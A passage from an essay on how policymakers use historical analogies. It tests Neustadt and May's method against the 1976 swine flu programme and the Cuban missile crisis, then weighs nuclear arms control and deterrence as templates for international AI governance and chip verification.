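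Analogies may affect what people remember about the present case. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) cites research in which a comparison changed how people remembered the issue of gay rights. A leader whose memory had changed this way would have trouble noticing a mismatch between the analogy and the present case, because the facts as he recalled them would already fit.

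Holding on to an analogy is sometimes reasonable. Jervis called theories both necessary and dangerous, and an official who dropped a sound comparison at the first contrary report would be easy to mislead. It is also hard to tell why someone holds on to an analogy. Ball's colleagues rejected his warnings about the Korean parallel, but several of them were already committed to a larger war and might have rejected any argument against it.

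### Whether haste makes the choice worse

There is little direct evidence that a hurried leader will choose a worse analogy. None of the experiments above compared people who had to decide quickly with people who had longer. The students who missed the fortress analogy were not in an emergency, and more time with the problem did not seem to help. Gick and Holyoak had some students work on the tumour problem for ten minutes before reading the story, and they were no more likely to see the connection than those who read the story first.

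According to Blair and colleagues, May found that policymakers rely on the first comparison that comes to mind, and Jervis complained that they do not consider several before settling on one. But both were describing a general habit, and some of the decisions they studied took a long time.

The crises already discussed don't show a clear pattern either. Truman took five days to commit ground troops to Korea, and the record of his two main meetings contains no serious rival to the analogy with the 1930s. That fits the idea that haste narrows the choice of analogies. But Kennedy's advisers had only about a week before the blockade of Cuba, and some of them raised Pearl Harbor as an argument against a surprise attack. Eden had three months between the seizure of the canal and the invasion of Egypt, and he kept to the 1930s comparison throughout. Johnson's advisers had some nine months and wrote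 long papers about two source cases, yet they let Lodge's remark about Munich pass without testing it.

Four experiments by Ghilani and colleagues provide better indirect evidence about knowledge. They tested whether a lesson from the past changes people's forecasts about real events. In two of them, participants read either that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 had helped cause the Second World War, or that appeasement at Munich had. They then read that the United States had been either uncompromising or conciliatory in its nuclear negotiations with Iran, and estimated how Iran would behave. If the lesson mattered, participants should have expected a worse result when American policy repeated the mistake they had just read about.

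Across all four experiments, the average effect was tiny, at 0.08 of a standard deviation. Among people whose knowledge of the present situation was one standard deviation below average, it was 0.24, which is still modest. Officials surprised by a crisis also know little about it at first, so an analogy may influence them most in the opening days. That is an extrapolation from students and members of the public, who had no responsibility for the outcome and were under no pressure to decide.

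Haste probably does some harm, mainly by leaving the first comparison unchecked. But the examples of Eden and Johnson suggest that more time alone would not prevent the mistake.

### Experts outside the laboratory

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar thought that laboratory experiments made people look worse at finding analogies than they are. He sat in on biology lab meetings and found that the scientists used analogies often and effectively, mostly drawing on closely related biological problems. He and Isabelle Blanchette also asked people to invent their own analogies to support a political position. Ghilani and colleagues note that the analogies people produce in such work typically rest on structural similarities, especially causal ones.

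One reason for the difference may be the design of the experiments. A student in Gick and Holyoak's study succeeded only by recalling the one story the researchers had planted. Outside the laboratory, people can draw on everything they know, so they are more likely to find something with the right structure. An observer at a meeting, however, hears only the analogies that people mention and can't count the better ones that never occurred to them. Inventing an analogy to support a position is also easier than finding one to guide a decision, because the person already knows what point the comparison has to make.

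Officials, like Dunbar's scientists, often reason from past cases. Blair and colleagues cite research showing that this is particularly common among experts appointed to the American national security bureaucracy. A biologist comparing two related organisms can expect many of their visible similarities to reflect a shared mechanism, and can often test the comparison with another experiment. A secretary of state, by contrast, deals with few wars in a career and can't rerun any of them.

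Irrelevant comparisons can also sway experienced professionals. Besides the students, Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. The groups were small, but the participants were making judgements in their own field.

Detailed knowledge of why a past event turned out as it did seems to help. Someone who knows why the bombing of Bosnia was followed by a peace agreement is more likely to ask who will hold the ground in Libya. In government, that person is often a regional specialist or a middle-ranking official who served in the region, but a crisis tends to concentrate decisions among a few people at the top. If haste does worsen the choice of analogy, it may do so partly by excluding such people. A president can bring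 them in on the first day but will still need a way to test the comparisons they suggest.

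## Testing an analogy before acting on it

Neustadt and May proposed a test for analogies in *Thinking in Time* (1986). According to The New York Review of Books, they had found that the legislators, ambassadors and military officers in their Harvard course knew little history but constantly used analogies to support decisions they already believed were right. They suggested a few short exercises to do before discussing what action to take, since they didn't expect busy people to start reading history books.

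### The procedure

1. List what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed about the present case.
2. For each analogy that comes up, list the likenesses and the differences between the source case and the present case.
3. Ask "What's the story?" before asking "What's the problem?", and trace the issue back to its beginning.
4. State the odds at which you would bet on the outcome you expect.
5. Ask which new facts would change the decision.

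The first list mainly serves to expose presumptions, which people tend to treat as facts once a discussion is under way. For the second, *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) reports May's rule of thumb that anyone who can't name at least three likenesses and three differences should keep talking. The New York Review of Books suggests that such a list might have stopped Truman from invading North Korea in 1950, because his analogy with the 1930s supported only driving the North Koreans out of the South.

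The third step would have helped President Carter in 1979, when a senator asked about rumours of Soviet combat troops in Cuba. Satellite photographs confirmed that a unit was there, and Carter's officials assumed that it had just arrived. Another senator demanded its withdrawal, and support dwindled for the arms control treaty that Carter was trying to get through the Senate. The unit had almost certainly been in Cuba since 1962. Men who had dealt with the missile crisis that year, such as Dean Rusk and Robert McNamara, could have said so, but nobody asked them.

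Odds are useful because people who agree that something is "possible" may disagree widely about how likely it is. An outline of the method by NASA's history office pairs setting odds with the last step, which is to ask what new evidence might change a presumption. Neustadt and May called this "Alexander's question", after a doctor who asked it at a 1976 meeting about swine flu.

Neustadt knew about that meeting because he and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, had investigated the swine flu programme for the health secretary who inherited it. Their 1978 report already contained much of the later method. The episode therefore illustrates the procedure well, but it isn't independent evidence that the procedure works.

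### Fort Dix

In January 1976, flu broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Most of the sick had that winter's ordinary strain, A/Victoria, but by 13 February laboratories had found swine flu in samples from five soldiers, one of whom had died. The virus was related to the one experts blamed for the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans.

Blood tests revealed eight more cases, making thirteen in all. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) puts the number of infected recruits at about 230, although estimates at the time ran as high as 500. None of the interviewed patients had been near pigs, so the virus had evidently passed from person to person. It seems to have disappeared from the base during February. Doctors searching the surrounding area found only the A/Victoria strain.

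A committee of outside experts met on 10 March at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency in Atlanta that tracked epidemics. Most later said they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist who attended, thought a pandemic very likely. The committee members did not compare their estimates. They agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it.

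David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memorandum in which he called the situation "go or no go" and proposed vaccinating 213 million people in three months. He described widespread swine flu the next winter as "a strong possibility". On 15 March he met David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare. Mathews wrote to the budget director the same day that the 1918 virus would return and, according to projections, "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Within five days, officials had turned a risk that most of the experts thought unlikely into a firm forecast of the worst case.

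President Ford met a group of scientists on 24 March, including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines. Immediately afterwards he announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American.

### Making vaccine and giving it

If someone had drawn up the first list in the middle of March, it might have looked like this:

| | The virus | The vaccine |
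| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | It had spread between people on one base, and nobody had found it spreading elsewhere | Manufacturers had to secure eggs within weeks to produce enough for the next winter |
| Unclear | Whether it was still spreading, and how severe it would be | How many doses children needed, who would pay for injuries, and how fast the states could work |
| Presumed | A pandemic always follows the appearance of a new strain | Vaccination could not keep up with an epidemic that had already started |

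This list would have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to give it. The deadline applied only to manufacture. Flu vaccine was grown in fertilised hens' eggs, and the manufacturers had just finished the next season's supply. Sencer and Millar (2006) explain in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that if the roosters went to slaughter as usual, production could not restart for several months. The case for injecting everyone before a second outbreak rested on the two presumptions in the bottom row, and there were months left to check them.

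*Reflections*, the closing chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's report, makes the same point about Sencer's memorandum, which applied the manufacturers' deadline to the whole programme. Interviewed for *Swine flu of 1976* (2009) during that year's pandemic, Fineberg still called this single decision the "fundamental strategic flaw".

The presumption about new strains was based on very few cases. Experts had seen pandemics follow new strains in 1957 and 1968, and some believed in a regular cycle. Kilbourne had written in the New York Times that pandemics came every eleven years. Fineberg says this cycle had no predictive value. He attributes the belief in it to the rarity of pandemics, which gives scientists a long time to think about each one.

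### The comparison with 1918

The 1918 analogy would have passed May's test easily:

| Likenesses | Differences |
| --- | --- |
| The viruses were related | Doctors now had antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia, which had killed many flu patients in 1918 |
| Healthy young soldiers fell ill, and one died | Flu of this type had been mild when it was last common in people, in the 1920s |
| Most people under 50 had no antibodies | At Fort Dix the ordinary strain had prevailed over it |

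The first two differences affected how deadly a pandemic would be, but not whether one would come. They should have made Mathews doubt his figure of a million deaths. The similarity between the viruses was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because laboratories could not yet measure how dangerous a strain was. Officials knew that the two viruses were related, but not whether they shared whatever had made the older one so lethal.

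The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were two other source cases. Both were much milder than the 1918 pandemic. Most of the vaccine came too late in both years, which was a good argument for starting manufacture early. The memory of 1918 did more to make officials want everyone vaccinated before the virus reappeared. Sencer and Millar say that the CDC compared the threat with 1957 and 1968 and deliberately played down 1918, but Sencer's own memorandum gave the 1918 death toll in the second of its opening facts.

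Asking for the story would also have turned up practical warnings. The largest recent campaign, with Sabin's polio vaccine, had reached 100 million people in two seasons, and Sencer wanted to reach twice as many in one. In January 1976, before anyone had heard of the Fort Dix virus, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people injured by recommended vaccines. According to Sencer and Millar, the surgeon general's office sent the proposal back with a handwritten note: "This is not a problem." That summer the vaccine makers refused to release their product until the government protected them from lawsuits.

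### Putting numbers on the risk

Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, would not put a number on the chance of a pandemic because they thought it unprofessional to give laymen figures unsupported by laboratory evidence. Fineberg objects that an event is "possible" whether the odds are one in ten or one in a million, so a president can't tell from the word whether the danger is growing or shrinking.

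If officials had used numbers, they would also have had to separate two questions that Mathews treated as one: whether a pandemic would come, and whether it would be as deadly as the one in 1918. If the chance of a pandemic was 10 percent, and the chance that it would be that deadly if it came was also 10 percent, the chance of another 1918 was 1 in 100. If both figures were 2 percent, it was 1 in 2,500.

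Such odds would not have shown that the programme was foolish. A one-in-2,500 chance of a million deaths means 400 expected deaths, and a 1 percent chance means 10,000. Fineberg compares acting against unlikely disasters to insuring a house. Going without insurance is reckless, even though the person who advises against buying it turns out to be right in most years. But a vaccine stockpile was also a form of insurance. The extra benefit of vaccinating everyone immediately was preventing the deaths that would otherwise occur between a second outbreak and the end of an emergency campaign. Ford needed an estimate of those deaths more than any other figure, but his advisers did not give him even a rough one.

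### Alexander's question

Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, came closest to raising this on 10 March. He asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. He spoke mildly, Sencer, who was chairing the meeting, did not ask him to elaborate, and the committee never answered.

*Reflections* suggests one possible answer, which was to make the vaccine, prepare the clinics and start injections automatically if a second outbreak reached a given size. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling because immunity takes about two weeks to develop after vaccination, while flu develops in days and can cross the country by air. Sencer and Millar repeated this argument thirty years later. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne also defended immediate vaccination as the position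 best supported by the science of the time.

Some sceptical health officials later claimed that, if they had already had the vaccine, they could have planned and completed the vaccinations within two months of a second outbreak. That seems optimistic, since the programme reached only about a fifth of the population in ten weeks, though people would surely have come forward faster if others were falling ill. Stockpiling would have been risky. But even an official who preferred immediate vaccination could have answered Alexander by setting a date and agreeing to cancel the injections if no new cases had appeared by then.

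The World Health Organization chose to wait and see. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, attributes this policy to WHO members' limited capacity to produce vaccine, so it was not necessarily the result of better reasoning.

### The injections and the suspension

The injections began on 1 October, later than planned. There had been a dispute over lawsuits, and trials had shown that one dose did not protect children well. On 11 October three people over 70 with heart conditions died after getting their injections at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Investigators found no link to the vaccine, but nine states briefly suspended their programmes.

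In November 1976 doctors in Minnesota began to report vaccinated patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis. According to *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States*, 1,098 people developed the syndrome between October and the end of January 1977, and 532 of them had recently had the swine flu vaccine. The added risk was just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations. Hardly anyone would have noticed a risk that small during a pandemic. But doctors could trace all the swine flu they had found to pigs, except for a single case in Missouri, and officials could not ask people to consent to a risk they had not yet measured. They suspended the programme on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine.

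Like the Vietnam decisions, Ford's March decision should not be judged by its outcome alone. Its main fault was that he had no agreed basis for changing course. As the months passed without new cases, his advisers could still tell him, as they had in March, that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown.

### Pearl Harbor and 1914 in the Cuban missile crisis

The book's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis. When President Kennedy first met his advisers about the Soviet missiles on 16 October 1962, he leaned towards bombing the sites. George Ball and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, were among those who objected that a surprise attack would be "Pearl Harbor in reverse".

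Dean Acheson, whom the president had asked for advice, thought the comparison with Pearl Harbor was false. The Japanese had attacked without provocation or warning, thousands of miles from home, while the Soviet Union was secretly putting nuclear missiles ninety miles from Florida after President Kennedy had publicly warned against it. These differences were a good argument that the United States had a right to act, but a weaker answer to Robert Kennedy, who objected to a sudden attack that would kill large numbers of people in a small country. The blockade met his objection because it gave the Soviet Union notice.

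Kennedy had also read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of how the European powers went to war in 1914. Donato writes that he was determined not to let a later historian describe his administration stumbling into catastrophe in the same way. Unlike the moral argument from Pearl Harbor, this was a warning that one side's military moves might force the other to respond before either had time to think. General Curtis LeMay, the air force chief of staff, told Kennedy that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich. Other advisers brought up Suez and the Berlin blockade, but the group soon dropped both. Neustadt and May, whom Donato quotes, thought it unusual that the advisers used analogies sparingly and subjected them "to scrutiny".

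### The Mayaguez

On 12 May 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, with about forty men aboard. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, had taken over the country less than a month before. President Ford remembered the *Pueblo*, a navy intelligence ship that North Korea had captured in 1968 and whose crew it had held for eleven months. He concluded that he should act before the Cambodians could move the men to the mainland.

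Three days after the seizure, American marines landed on the island of Koh Tang, where Ford's advisers presumed the crew was. The crew was elsewhere, and the Cambodians released them that same morning. Forty-one American servicemen died in the operation, 23 of them in a helicopter crash in Thailand. The New York Review of Books, listing the fiascoes in *Thinking in Time*, describes the operation as a "rescue" that killed more Americans than it saved.

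The first list might have helped here, because the plan depended on the crew's whereabouts, which belonged under "unclear." A list of differences would have included that the *Pueblo* was a spy ship and the *Mayaguez* carried containers, so the Cambodians had less reason to keep it. The Cambodian government was also so new that a local commander might have seized the ship without orders. But Ford had a reason to hurry, because a later rescue would have been much harder if the Cambodians had hidden the crew on the mainland, and he couldn't know that the Cambodians were about to release the men.

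### Good method or good luck

Kennedy's method probably explains why he chose a blockade. It explains much less of why the crisis ended peacefully.

The New York Review of Books credits Kennedy with waiting and with scrutinising his advisers' assumptions about the Soviet build-up. Acheson later put the outcome down to "plain dumb luck". Kennedy could wait because the Soviets did not yet know that he had found the missiles. If the news had leaked on the first day, he might well have ordered the air strike he then favoured. His advisers believed that there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba when there were more than 40,000, and they did not know that these troops had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. On 27 October Soviet officers on the island shot down an American reconnaissance plane without permission from Moscow. Kennedy chose not to retaliate, but he could not control what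 other officers might do next.

Later evidence about the warheads makes the air strike look even more dangerous than it did at the time, so Kennedy's caution was wiser than he could have known. That was partly luck, although the comparison with 1914 gave him reason to worry about this kind of hidden danger. A slower and less destructive first step also left time to discover mistakes.

The contrast with the *Mayaguez* does not fairly test the method, because Neustadt and May chose both cases knowing how they had ended. A researcher who looks for careful reasoning behind successes and careless reasoning behind failures will usually find it. Nor was anyone in 1962 following their procedure, which they developed later.

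### Khong's four warnings

Thirty years after *Analogies at War*, Khong returned to the subject in *International Affairs*. Kramer and Muttreja (2022) summarise that journal issue in *International relations*. Khong advises policymakers to avoid fixing on the first analogy that comes to mind, to take differences between past and present seriously, to consider alternative analogies, and to test what the analogy predicts.

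The second warning is close to Neustadt and May's list of differences. The first and third put more emphasis on looking for rival source cases. Brands and Suri similarly suggest in History & Policy (2016) comparing the present with two, three or four past events to avoid becoming locked into one. In March 1976, this would have meant taking the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 as seriously as the one in 1918.

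The fourth warning adds the most because it makes the analogy a hypothesis that later events can contradict, which gives officials a way to answer Alexander's question. If 1976 was going to be like 1918, the virus should have turned up outside Fort Dix at some point, but it was hard to say when. Sencer and Millar note that after the first outbreak of April 1918, at Fort Riley in Kansas, flu did not become widespread until late summer. Someone who believed the analogy could therefore treat a quiet spring and early summer as further confirmation. By October the continued quiet no longer fit the 1918 pattern, but the injections started anyway. The test works only if officials write down the prediction and its date in advance.

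### Whether such tests work

An author can choose which similarities and differences to list so that they support the answer he wants, as McGeorge Bundy's memorandum on the French war in Vietnam shows. Sencer's 1976 memorandum had a similar weakness. It gave arguments for and against four options, but Sencer included three of them so that they would be rejected.

Ford's staff tried to test the proposal. Budget officials gave him a page of "uncertainties", which Cooper dealt with quickly at a meeting on 22 March. Two days later Ford asked the assembled scientists for a show of hands and then for objections. He offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who wanted to voice doubts privately, but nobody came. One person present later regretted not saying that injections should wait for evidence of a real threat. Many of the scientists assumed that Ford had already decided. Alexander, who had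 asked the right question two weeks earlier, was absent because nobody had put him on the list. Ford seems to have wanted an honest answer, but good intentions and a formal chance to object were not enough to get one.

Khong doubts that advice can do much about the biases in analogical reasoning, because they come from how people ordinarily recall and process information. Officials can know that the first comparison that comes to mind may be a poor one and still find it convincing.

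Lack of time is a weaker reason than it seems for skipping the shorter exercises. A group can sort facts from presumptions in an hour, and Ford had two weeks in 1976 and Kennedy had six days. Tracing the history of an issue takes longer and depends on finding people who remember it.

There is little evidence that the procedure improves decisions. No study seems to compare officials who used it with officials who did not. Neustadt and May relied on case studies, and Donato's further examples, such as the invasion of Iraq in 2003, are guesses about what might have gone better. Fineberg said in 2009 that policymakers had learned to separate preparation from the decision to vaccinate. If he is right, that is an achievement, but the lesson came from one painful failure and does not show that the general method works.

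The closest experimental evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency funded between 2011 and 2015. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found that volunteers with less than an hour of training, including advice on using base rates, made forecasts 6 to 11 percent more accurate than those of untrained volunteers. This is encouraging for the step about odds, but the volunteers answered well-defined questions and had no policy to defend.

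Neustadt and May hoped only for "a little sharper sense of purpose here, a little clearer sense of danger there". The events of March 1976 suggest that who tests an analogy matters at least as much as which exercise they use. *Reflections* recommends having competent scientists from outside the small circle of flu specialists check the specialists' logic. Ford could have arranged that in the two weeks between the committee's meeting and his announcement.

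## Nuclear rivalry and arms control as a template for AI

Neustadt and May's list of likenesses and differences depends on everyone having the same source case in mind, but people who compare AI with nuclear weapons are often thinking of different ones. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them by subject into four groups: the first attempts to control the atom in the 1940s, strategy between rival powers, treaties and international agencies, and the safety regulation of industries such as nuclear power. An adviser who says that AI is "like nuclear" could mean any of these, and each suggests a different policy.

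Hatz also found that many authors don't treat the nuclear past as a model to copy. Some borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence, and some draw warnings. Others cite the radical plans of the 1940s to show that governments can seriously consider sharing control of a dangerous technology. Hatz argues that the two technologies can be much less alike for these uses than for copying. That seems right for concepts and bold proposals, but less so for warnings. For example, Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, but this supports the claim that AI companies will fail to keep their secrets only if the causes of those leaks are also present in AI companies.

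### Opposite lessons from one rivalry

People who agree that the US-Soviet rivalry is the right source case can still use it to support opposite remedies.

One group sees AI as a race for lasting supremacy, like the earlier races to build the atomic bomb and reach space, and favours a heavily funded national programme to win it. The United States built the atomic bomb in about three years because it feared that Germany would build one first. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States created NASA and a new defence research agency within a year and put money into science education. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, and the American investor Marc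 Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

The other group remembers the aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis, in which both governments came close to a war that neither wanted. It sees the danger as shared and the remedy as a reliable way to talk, followed by agreed limits and ways for each side to verify that the other complies.

Admirers of the nuclear race tend to leave out that the Americans twice overestimated their rival. American investigators discovered in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued. After Sputnik, many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, but by September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States had. The Americans weren't necessarily wrong to start, since nobody in 1942 could be sure about Germany,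 but an official who wants to repeat the race should ask how good the evidence about the other side is.

The leading AI project may also have only a short lead over its rivals. Hatz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, so the project would have little spare time for safety work. McNamara (2024) adds in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that leaders who describe AI as an arms race intensify the competition. Most of the scholars in Hatz's review think this description is wrong for AI as a whole, because AI has uses throughout the economy and is not one kind of weapon.

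### What the superpowers agreed to count

During the missile crisis, Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. Two days later he had his acceptance of a settlement read out on Moscow radio because the usual channels were slow. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link, the "hotline", and it was working by the end of August. The link was easy to accept because it limited nothing and needed no inspectors. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967.

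Limits on weapons took longer. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred nationwide defences against long-range missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers and the United States with an advantage in warheads and bombers. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States, so neither side could expect a decisive lead, and each feared that the other would answer new defences by building more missiles.

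According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the Soviets rejected inspections because they feared espionage. The negotiators therefore limited what satellites could see, such as missile silos. The interim agreement did not limit the warheads inside a missile, which satellites could not count. Both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads while the number of launchers stayed within the limits.

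The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went much further. Talks began in November 1981, collapsed two years later when new American missiles started to arrive in Western Europe, and resumed in 1985. The treaty, signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, gave up about twice as many as the Americans did. In return, the Americans removed missiles that could hit Soviet territory within minutes. Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending.

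This time Moscow accepted inspectors. Each country declared where its missiles were, and officials from the other came to count and measure them. Glaser (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification*, counts about 850 on-site inspections, which continued until 2001. Americans kept watch at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The SS-20, which the treaty banned, looked very similar to the SS-25, which it allowed, so the Americans X-rayed missiles leaving Votkinsk. They also had a detector that could tell the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

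The United States, like the Soviet Union, worried about spies. It had asked for the right to inspect almost any site, but dropped the demand in August 1987, when it looked as if Moscow might agree and send inspectors into American plants.

| Agreement | What it limited | Who checked | Time to agree | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotline (1963) | Nothing | Nobody | Eight months from the missile crisis | No expiry date |
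| SALT interim agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Each side, by satellite | Two and a half years | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Missile defences | Each side, by satellite | Two and a half years | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Banned a whole class of missiles | Each side, by satellite and inspection | Six years | United States withdrew in 2019 |
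| New START (2010) | Long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | Each side, by satellite and inspection | About a year | Expired in February 2026 |

Negotiators finished New START quickly because they could adapt methods from an earlier treaty, START, which had taken nine years to negotiate. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and since the treaty expired, no treaty has limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. Anyone who now recommends arms control for AI is recommending an approach that the United States and Russia have mostly stopped using.

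Verification failures did not end the treaties. Across INF, START and New START, Baker found only one allegation of a serious secret violation. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. The accusation came about five years after Russia began developing the missile, and five years later Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100. Under the ABM Treaty, American satellites spotted a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The United States found out both times, but politics determined what happened next. The Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar, while Russia kept the missile and the INF Treaty collapsed.

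### Whether chips can be counted like missiles

One of Baker's examples of a limit in an AI treaty is a rule that developers must stop training a model if its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level. Satellites cannot detect this ability, so Baker turns to something physical, the specialised chips used for training. The largest models need thousands of these chips, and very few companies can make them.

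Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. In one method that Baker describes, each chip has a unique number, and inspectors choose numbers at random and ask the operator to produce those chips. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, elsewhere. If inspectors ask for 300, the chance that none of the 300 is missing is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent, so they would have about a 95 percent chance of noticing.

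They would also have to look for undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that outsiders could detect a hidden data centre with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The paper notes that this rests on a single study and that ways of hiding data centres need more research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that inspectors would probably know about the large clusters of chips and that small secret ones are the likelier gap.

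Inspectors would learn less from counting chips than from counting missiles, because the same chip can forecast the weather or help train a cyberweapon. Baker would therefore require chips to have built-in features for checking their use, such as a tamper-evident record of activity. SALT limited launchers, but warheads multiplied. Similarly, a treaty that limited chips would leave developers free to get more from each one with better algorithms, so a ceiling that seemed safe at first could allow a much more dangerous model a few years later. Baker accepts that negotiators would have to keep revising any such threshold.

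Baker's main argument is about whether governments would accept these checks. They would probably object that inspectors might steal secrets, that inspections cost too much, and that they had no legal precedent. Baker replies that nuclear powers overcame all three objections:

- The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. New START inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid the design.
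- By Baker's rough estimate, inspecting data centres would cost no more, or not much more, than states already accept for inspections of civilian nuclear material.
- Every strong system grew out of a weaker one. The superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones.

Baker concludes that the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those arms controllers have managed before, provided that engineers first develop affordable ways of checking chips without exposing what is on them and governments first set up a modest system that they can expand later.

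Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for the AI company OpenAI, calls these conditions "tall orders". Another weakness is that the argument takes the difficulties one at a time and finds a nuclear case that dealt with each. The INF Treaty dealt with the problem of military secrets, but it involved two governments that owned all the missiles and had agreed to destroy the entire class, so a single banned missile proved a violation. An AI treaty would have to simultaneously protect secrets, bind private owners and allow most uses of the same equipment.

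Some of the preparation has begun since Baker wrote. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of data centres as possible now, though they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks that governments could introduce in about a year on where chips are, who uses them and for what. They designed these checks for American export controls but note that the checks could also help monitor an international agreement.

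The main parties to an AI treaty would be the United States and China. The superpowers owned their missiles, but neither government owns most of the equipment for AI, because private companies build the models and run many of the data centres. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments would matter as well, since Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre that has compared inspections under 33 treaties, expects a multilateral AI treaty to need a mixture of existing inspection systems. Superpower treaties, in which rivals inspect each other, would supply only part of that mixture.

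Time is the greatest obstacle in a crisis. New START took about a year to negotiate even though its methods were largely worked out in advance, and frontier AI can change a great deal in a year. Governments could copy the hotline sooner than any other part of this history, and they have started to. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). They also planned further talks on AI's risks and benefits for that November, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI and argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

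### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) borrow from deterrence instead. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. They apply the same logic to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state tried to use it to dominate the others, they argue, rivals would sabotage the project, first through covert action or cyberattacks and as a last resort by bombing data centres, and this threat would deter any state from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

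*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects both of the more familiar remedies. It argues that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be hard to hide and would provoke the sabotage its backers hoped to outpace, and that nobody could verify a moratorium. It also compares Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to the ABM Treaty, which helped keep deterrence stable by leaving both sides open to attack. MAIM likewise depends on each side's AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage.

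The parallel between nuclear deterrence and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is weak in the two respects that matter most. MAIM has to deter a research project, whose progress rivals would have to judge from outside, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Nuclear deterrence also makes a first strike pointless because the victim can still retaliate, while MAIM relies on the threat of a first strike. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is probably a closer analogy. The bombing destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then built a secret nuclear weapons programme that came close to success before the 1991 Gulf War exposed it.

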